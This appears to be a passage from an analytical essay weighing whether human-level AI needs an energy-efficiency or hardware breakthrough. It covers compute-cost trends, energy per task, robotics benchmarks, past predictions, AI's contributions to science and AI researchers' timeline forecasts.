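Believers in premise 5 say only a breakthrough can supply a saving of five orders of magnitude. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider the possible sources of that saving and dismiss most of them.

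Cheaper energy would require working, affordable fusion power to spread across the planet within 20 years, which they give less than a 1% chance. Even if power plants were free, transmission lines and data-centre cabling would still cost money. They also see less than a 1% chance of a transistor that uses 100,000 times less energy, since the laboratory candidates that they know of are meant to deliver only a twofold improvement. Better circuit design looks promising to them, but it might improve efficiency by only a factor of seven in 15 years, or a hundred with luck.

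They estimate the odds of a new computing technology separately. They see a 20% chance that by about 2035 somebody invents a device that beats the transistor on both price and energy, then a 5% chance that it is more than ten times better, then a 30% chance that manufacturers can scale it up in time, for a combined probability of 0.3%.

The remaining route is to need less computation. They think human-cost AGI is unlikely by 2043, but they are more than 99% sure that if it exists by then, it will be because it requires far less computation than a brain, while still using far more energy per operation. So although they set the strictest requirement for cost, they reject the inference from premise 3 to premise 5.

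AGI could need less computation than the brain for several reasons. A call-centre worker's brain has to keep running its visual areas, sense of smell and athletic reflexes throughout a phone call, but a program can leave those out. A computer can do arithmetic with a few thousand transistors, where a person uses billions of neurons. Language models also learn from words, which are already a compressed description of the world. However, first versions of a technology are usually wasteful, and engineers still struggle to copy muscles and photosynthesis.

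In 2018, Christiano said that playing chess far better than any human takes a brain much smaller than an insect's. In an essay discussing the remark, Byrnes found it plausible, because a network of under 50 million parameters can play at that level and a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thought that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better.

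### Replies on the Effective Altruism Forum

In a long exchange about the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, its main critic thought that AI programs had already refuted the use of the brain estimate to predict how much computation AI needs. If each spike at a synapse is equivalent to between one and ten million FLOP, matching the visual cortex should take millions of times more computation than anyone had used, yet programs already did as well as people on a range of visual tests. By the same measure, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, should have behaved like a brain of about a thousand neurons.

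The two replied that they did not believe this about GPT-3, that AI already beat human brains at some tasks, and that nobody would need to simulate neurons precisely. These concessions weaken the case for starting the calculation at 10^20 and working down. The critic granted that the essay allows for machines that need much less than a brain, but thought it gave them too little weight, and said that thousandfold savings over 20 years were common in software.

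The critic also raised the objection from the Landauer limit, calculating that even at 10^20 FLOP/s the brain would need at least 5 watts just to erase bits. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they do not think brains work near the limit, but did not explain how their figure avoids that implication.

Another complaint was about how the essay multiplies ten probabilities, including the 16%, to reach 0.4% for transformative AGI by 2043. The others include 60% for the invention of suitable algorithms, 40% for fast learning and 70% for the absence of a derailing war. The critic argued that better software can make up for worse chips and vice versa, and that a war would make AGI harder to build but not impossible. The two replied that each of their probabilities already assumes success in the earlier steps. That answers the objection that they ignored correlation, but it doesn't address the trade-offs.

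By the end, both sides agreed that they disagreed most about how fast AI would improve itself, which bears directly on premise 3. An AGI that cost $1,000 an hour would be too expensive to staff a shop, but companies would still run it to design chips and write better AI software, and each improvement would lower the cost of the next machine. If these improvements came quickly, the $25 threshold would matter much less, because expensive AGI would soon lead to cheap AGI.

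### How fast the computation per task is falling

Later measurements support the critic's confidence in software. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks on up to 93 models, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest market price. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

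To isolate the part of the price decline due to algorithms, they looked only at models that any company can host, since competition keeps profits on them low, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left about a threefold improvement a year. This is the relevant figure for energy, because a lower profit margin saves no electricity.

If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a machine that is a million times less energy-efficient than the brain would go from using $1,400 of electricity an hour to less than $25 in four years, with no change in hardware. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wanted computational needs to fall by three or four orders of magnitude, which would take six to eight and a half years at the same rate. These projections are very uncertain because the rate comes from less than two years of data on tasks that AI can already do, and nobody can measure how much computation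 an AGI will need at the start.

Other estimates of the price trend vary widely. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed capability fell between 9- and 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark, and 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions. Gundlach and colleagues think their figures are lower partly because they count tokens, since newer models cost less per token but use many more of them. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell 600-fold from 2020 to 2026, with the price of cheap models halving every 1.1 years.

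The most capable models haven't followed the trend. Du found almost no steady decline in cost for flagship models, because models that reason at length before they answer cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, and attributed roughly half of the progress on one science benchmark to higher spending per question. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles.

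A new capability tends to be expensive at first and then get cheap quickly. If AGI follows the same course, the first system will be expensive, and most of the later drop in price will come from software. Epoch AI warns that the price could fall more slowly for AGI than for a given benchmark score. Companies often make cheap models by training a small one to imitate a large one, but the small models are more brittle than their scores suggest, and below some size a model may be unable to act as a capable general agent.

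### Energy for a finished piece of work

Comparing the power drawn by a machine and a brain is misleading when one works faster than the other. A machine that draws a thousand times the brain's power but finishes a job ten times sooner uses only a hundred times the energy. Recent tests of AI agents (language models that can run programs and look things up) make it possible to estimate the energy used per job.

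*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert from a neighbouring field considerably longer. One required finding a paper about a five-dimensional black hole, reworking its equations for four dimensions, and solving them numerically while handling the points where they blow up. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 without human help. Several of its answers looked wrong until the specialists found errors in their own solutions.

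The 50 problems cost $116.28 in total, or $2.33 each. If we round up to $3 and assume that all of it paid for electricity at $0.07 per kilowatt-hour, each problem used at most 43 kilowatt-hours. A brain uses 0.16 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour day, so the machine used at most about 270 times as much energy as the physicist's brain. Most of the money must have gone to chips, staff and profit. If electricity made up 4% of the cost, which is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's proportion for a rented chip, the ratio falls to about 11, or to about 2 if we count the physicist's whole body, at 100 watts.

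These are list prices, and OpenAI may sell below cost. If it charged only a fifth of what the computation cost, the upper limit would rise from 270 to 1,350, still at the bottom of the range of thousands to millions. The problems also suit the machine because they have definite answers and use known techniques. Chandra and colleagues note that an agent cannot yet take a major question and decide which calculation is worth doing. The ratio therefore applies to this kind of work, not to everything a physicist does.

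Longer jobs cost more. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of physics research from start to finish, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting took an average of 1.73 hours and $26.91 per task, or about $16 an hour. Half the runs cost $15.24 or less, but one in twenty cost more than $90, which raised the average. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged about $3 an hour. Both models cost less than $25 an hour, though neither can do everything that a person paid that rate can.

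A machine's method affects its efficiency about as much as its chip does. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the same overall score on its tests, but Astra used a third as many output tokens and cost $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable.

None of these figures includes training. In 2026 Altman defended leaving it out, arguing that people also take a lot of energy to train, about 20 years of life and all the food they eat in that time. A body that uses 100 watts for 20 years consumes about 17,500 kilowatt-hours. A training run that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days uses 240 million kilowatt-hours, as much as raising nearly 14,000 people. Altman's comparison favours the machine only because one training run serves every copy of the model, whereas each person must be raised separately. Shared among 100 million users,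 the run comes to 2.4 kilowatt-hours each.

Byrnes's essay points out that by age 20, an engineer's brain has done about 20 times the computation it then does in a year of work. For AI, one published extrapolation from language models puts the ratio of training to a year of work at several hundred million. Training could therefore remain a barrier even where running the model is cheap. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that it would cost between $7 million and $700 billion after their five orders of magnitude of progress. They think even the top figure might be tolerable, because it would add around $10 an hour if spread over tens of billions of hours of work.

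### Gigawatts

How many machines the grid can support is a separate question from whether one can run. In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's worst case, an AGI needs a million H100s. The Memphis data centre, which has the capacity of 1.5 million, could already run it. Using more than a gigawatt for one human-level mind would be very inefficient, but it is possible.

If American power stations supplied only AGI, they could run 60 million machines that each used 1,000 times the brain's power. Since machines can work around the clock, they would match the hours of 250 million full-time workers, more than the country's entire workforce. If each machine used a million times the brain's power, the same stations could run 60,000, equal to 250,000 workers. AGI would still exist and could do very valuable research, but it could not take over the economy.

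Altman's remark at Davos, that future AI cannot get the power it needs without a breakthrough, is best read as a claim about numbers like these. New energy sources would allow more machines, but the first machine doesn't depend on them.

Even then, Byrnes expects the world to run out of chips long before it runs out of electricity, because making chips is much harder than making enough solar cells to power them. Cannell largely agrees but points out that the world produces less than 5 terawatts of electricity, which would run at most 250 million machines at 20 kilowatts each.

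### Robots

Cannell agreed with Byrnes except on robotics. He said energy efficiency matters a great deal for robots, and he expected robotics to keep lagging until engineers have hardware that works more like a brain.

A self-contained robot has to carry its energy. If a humanoid used a 2-kilowatt-hour battery only for thinking, the battery would run a 20-watt brain for 100 hours, a 1,000-watt AI chip for two hours, and a computer that draws 1,000 times as much power as the brain for six minutes. A computer that draws 10,000 times as much would run for 36 seconds. The motors would also need power. The 1,000-fold gap would make the robot useless, though it would add just $1.40 an hour to a data centre's bill.

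Most robots don't need to do their heavy computation on board, because a data centre can do it and send the results by radio. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, much less than a person's reaction time, though networks add further delays. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* suggests having a simple autopilot handle routine movement and call on the AGI only for tricky decisions, so that one AGI could control several robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that a robot standing still doesn't have to run its walking software.

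A robot that relies on a remote computer fails where it loses its connection, for example underground, deep under water, or on a battlefield where an enemy jams the radio. To exercise full human judgement there, it would need something close to the brain's efficiency, or an AGI that needs much less computation than a brain.

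## Which comes first: general AI or the breakthroughs

None of the breakthroughs has arrived. No complete machine built on a different kind of hardware comes close to a thousandfold gain over a GPU, and cultures of living neurons can barely distinguish a 0 from a 1. Nearly all the AI in use in December 2026 runs on conventional chips. If AGI had to wait for better hardware, AI on these chips should level off well before it can do the full range of human cognitive work.

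### Solved problems and finished programs

AI progress in mathematics shows no sign of levelling off. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unproved since 1859, which he had worked on with the company's AI model, Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several different checkers. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, had shown colleagues his own proof months earlier. They are still working through his 900-page draft, and if it holds up, the AI matched what a person had already done without it.

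The Riemann hypothesis is only the most famous case. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, of which it lists 63% as fully solved. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it had no result to release for about nine in ten. They estimate very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing for each result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each result cost about eleven times that, or $1,100 to $11,000, which is between three days' and six weeks' pay for a mathematician on $100,000 a year.

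The software tasks that AI can complete have grown longer too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer who used AI to translate Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language into another in under two weeks. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that the length of coding task AI can complete doubles every four to four and a half months, a six- to eightfold increase each year.

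AI companies use this ability on their own products. Anthropic rates its research and development work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" refers to level AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work had reached AL5. Anthropic derived the figures from its internal records and published them in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

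METR, a research group that tests AI systems, tried to measure how much this help speeds Anthropic up. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded in November that AI there was improving roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI itself, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The plausible range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and the estimate is based on scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic also redacted the most important data as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

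### Dishes, laundry and definitions of AGI

The record in robotics is weaker. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice rounds, then attempts the task in ten new rooms with only the notes and code it wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best performer, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including every attempt with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt. Every model could walk the robot to its goal, but across all models only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry reached the washing machine.

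A lack of energy-efficient hardware is an unlikely cause. The simulated robot carries no battery, so its controller can use as much power as a data centre supplies. Progress has also been quick without any new kind of chip. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. The top two systems are now general language models, ahead of every program built specifically for robots. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

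How much this evidence matters depends on the definition of AGI. Dettmers requires AGI to do physical work, as do Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, and by that standard a machine that cannot load a dishwasher is a long way from qualifying. If AGI means nearly all cognitive work, the evidence is much more favourable, but it comes mainly from theorems, programs and the physics calculations in *TheoPhysEval*, which are easy to train on because their answers can be checked. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond such fields, and that a model able to settle the hardest questions in mathematics would still struggle to plan a wedding. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, requires the full cognitive range of the human brain, of which mathematics and coding are only a part.

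### How the dated predictions have fared

Krauss assumed in 2015 that energy efficiency would keep doubling every three years, and estimated that computers would take 120 years to match the brain. At that rate, chips would have become eight times as efficient by 2024. Nvidia's Titan X, a graphics card from 2015, did about 2.5 × 10^10 FLOP/J, and the company's 2024 Blackwell chip does 2.2 × 10^12, or 88 times as many. Using 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones could account for a factor of four. The remaining factor of 22 is still a doubling about every two years, at which rate his 40 doublings would take 80 years instead of 120.

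Krauss's link between efficiency and thinking has held up much worse. He estimated that a machine with the capacity of a human mind, running on a brain's power, was 40 doublings of efficiency away, but AI was proving famous theorems after fewer than ten. A defender could reply that proving theorems is a small part of thinking and that the rest may need the remaining doublings. But then the number of doublings doesn't predict what machines will be able to do along the way, which weakens it as a reason not to expect thinking machines soon.

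In 2020, Dettmers wrote that hardware could realistically become another 100 times more capable and that expecting more was wishful thinking. Single chips have not yet passed that limit. Blackwell does about 20 times as many 16-bit operations a second as the V100, the leading chip when many of that year's models were being trained. But the prediction failed for systems of many chips. Epoch AI measured fivefold yearly growth in the computation used to train leading language models, which amounts to a more than 10,000-fold increase over six years. Developers achieved this by spending more, linking more chips and training for longer. Dettmers had expected communication between chips to cancel most of the benefit of linking more of them.

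He predicted that quantum computers would overtake classical ones in 2035 and that scaling would become infeasible by December 2027. Neither date has arrived yet.

Stiefel and Coggan estimated that a machine that outdoes one person would need nearly 10^15 watts, though they named no year. No data centre draws even a ten-thousandth of that, yet the models running in them are better than nearly everybody at mathematics. Their estimate is compatible with this only if mathematics takes a small fraction of the brain's computation, or if a machine can do it with far less computation than a brain. Either way, a developer can automate a large and highly paid part of human thought without matching the brain's computation, which is hard to explain under Stiefel and Coggan's premise. Their claim could still hold for the remaining abilities.

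### AI's contribution to chips, materials, fusion and brain research

AI on present hardware may also come first and help people find the new physics and biology. Genewein and colleagues list chips among the things AI could improve for its successors, and they cite Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve as a working example. In AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round.

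AlphaEvolve made one of the matrix-multiplication routines behind Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that Google planned to put in a future AI chip. Experts had already refined this hardware for years, and the savings were small. At 1% each, it would take nearly 700 successive gains to reach a thousandfold improvement.

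Google also uses AlphaChip to arrange the parts of its AI chips. Google reported that on a recent generation, AlphaChip's layouts had 6.2% less wiring than those of human experts, and shorter wires use less energy. Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested the published method against older placement software and found that it often did no better. Google replied that Kahng's team had skipped the step in which the system learns from earlier chips.

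New devices need new materials, and the reported numbers for materials are larger but less meaningful. In 2023, Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that a neural network had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be worth trying to make. Other laboratories had already made 736 of them independently. In the same month, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists rechecked the X-ray measurements and concluded that none of the 41 was a new material. A computer can predict a crystal in seconds, but identifying what a laboratory has actually made is still slow. Nobody has yet used one of these predictions to build a switch that leaks less current than a silicon one.

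AI has partly controlled experimental fusion reactors. Jonas Degrave and colleagues trained a neural network in simulation, then let it run the 19 magnetic coils of a Swiss reactor. The network held the hot plasma in several shapes, including two separate droplets at once. In 2024 a team led from Princeton used AI at an American reactor to predict a common type of plasma instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and avoid it. Neither reactor produces net power, and even if one did, fusion power would not raise a computer's energy efficiency (FLOP/J).

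AI's largest effect may be in neuroscience, because it traces the neurons in a connectome. Without it, nobody could have mapped an adult fly's brain at the present scale. Even so, people spent about 33 person-years correcting the tracing of roughly 140,000 neurons. At that rate, a human brain would take 20 million person-years, so the next generation of tracing programs will be useful to the extent that they leave fewer mistakes for people to correct.

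All of these systems are older than the models that proved the theorems of 2026, and newer ones may do better. So far, these systems have delivered faster work on existing chips and many candidates for laboratories to test, but none has produced a new kind of computer.

### What a fast researcher still has to wait for

More thinking cannot eliminate the time it takes to build hardware. Berkeley researchers described the FinFET, a transistor that reduces current leakage, in 1999, and Intel began selling chips that used it in 2012. TSMC, the company that makes most advanced chips, announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024, even though the factory used a process TSMC was already running in Taiwan. A new device would also need new machines and suppliers. Biological components take time to grow, too. Neurons for the CL1 take about three months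 to grow and mature, and a brain organoid takes about a year.

Suppose a new device needs four years of analysis and design, then six years of building, growing and testing. An AI that did the analysis and design a hundred times faster would cut the four years to two weeks but would not shorten the six. If such an AI arrived in 2027, its device would reach customers in 2033. AI could shorten the six years somewhat, for example by replacing some tests with simulations or by running many experiments at once. But it could not start an experiment that depends on the result of another until that result was in.

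Software has no such delay, because an AI company can put a better program on all its chips within days. An AI that can do research well would therefore speed up AI software sooner than physics or biology. If software alone is enough to reach AGI, AGI would arrive first and then help produce the hardware.

That conclusion depends on the "if". An AI that falls short of AGI could help people invent the hardware AGI requires, and then the breakthrough would still come first, but sooner than it would have without AI. So AI's help to science doesn't settle which comes first. It weakens forecasts of a long wait more than it weakens premise 5, since a date like 2135 assumes that researchers work no faster than they did in 2015.

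### Waiting for an algorithm

Some researchers agree that AGI needs a breakthrough but think it must come in software. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said before he left, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models), according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Both have started companies to look for the missing idea, and neither is waiting for a new kind of chip.

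Their case rests largely on how little experience people need to learn. The Transformer article says its writer spent 50 supervised hours behind the wheel before getting a Florida driving licence, or 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far, plus billions of simulated miles, and one may still drive in circles. The comparison leaves out the teenager's 16 years of practice at seeing and moving, and whatever evolution built in. Even a generous allowance for these leaves a wide gap in learning rather than in energy use.

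A language model also stops learning once its developers finish training it, because its weights no longer change. LeCun's alternative is a world model, a program that learns to predict how a compressed summary of a scene will change, instead of predicting each word or pixel. A robot running one of Meta's world models moved objects it had never seen before. Other start-ups are pursuing reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

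Tim Genewein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, names similar weaknesses in *What comes after AGI?* (2026): learning continuously, modelling the world, making decisions and forming genuinely new concepts. He reports no consensus on whether fixing them requires new designs. In the longer report, he and his colleagues observe that algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year for a decade, largely through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. This is good evidence that no great discovery is needed to reduce the computation that existing abilities require, but weaker evidence about abilities that no program has yet.

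The mathematical results challenge one item in the list, the claim that language models cannot form new concepts. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant fields. Eight months later Alpöge and Claude had a proof. Mathematicians are now studying how it works, and if they find a new idea in it, the claim will be hard to maintain.

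An algorithmic breakthrough would be quicker to use than a physical one. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and it ran on existing chips. However, hardware could become a constraint again if the missing idea is a way for a machine to keep learning from its own experience. Such a machine would need its own stored weights, and with as many weights as a brain has synapses, it would use $14 to $140 of electricity an hour. Denser memory would then be very valuable. An AGI would avoid this problem if it had far fewer weights or stored only what it had learned since deployment.

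Transformer's article adds that language models may reach AGI before any of the alternatives is ready. Language models have kept improving while their critics look for something better.

### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in that year. In November, its forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revisited the date in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, which is close to AGI if AGI means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work.

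| Forecaster | What they are forecasting | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | AI that writes software almost unaided | May 2031 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI that can replace a company's software engineers | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
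| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the brain's full cognitive range | Two to three years |

The group's dates have changed a lot. Kokotajlo, who leads it, said at the end of 2025 that progress was slower than in the scenario and that his own estimate was now "around 2030", as The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported. Less than a year later, he and his colleagues were back at 2027. The biggest reason was METR's study. They calculate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, and even their most aggressive earlier forecast gave less than a 4% chance of that by November 2026. Since their earlier forecasts missed this so badly, the new date may also be wrong, and it now relies on a study whose main data are not public.

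Other forecasters moved in the same direction, but not as far. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman researcher existed by the end of 2028. At the start of 2026, Hassabis had expected AGI in three to five years, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Most of these people work on AI or on its dangers, and Mother Jones describes those who worry about AI catastrophe as a small group whose premises remain hotly contested.

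None of these forecasts requires a hardware breakthrough. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from the quality of AI's research judgement, the labour it saves and the share of work it leads. Isshiki (2026) explains in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the group's December 2025 model includes hardware limits in the form of shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. More of the same equipment would relieve all of these shortages.

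Forecasters can leave new devices out of their projections because most of the growth in AI's effective computation comes from other sources. Genewein and colleagues divide that growth into yearly factors of 1.5 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from investment and 3 from better algorithms, which multiply to about 11. If chips stopped improving, the product would still be 7.5.

Investment cannot multiply by 2.5 every year for long, and without that growth the yearly factor falls to 4.5. Better chips would then matter more than they do now. Genewein and colleagues themselves think AI progress under the current approach may equally well reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible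 bottlenecks. That analysis is where any evidence that a shortage of computing power is starting to hold the company back would appear.
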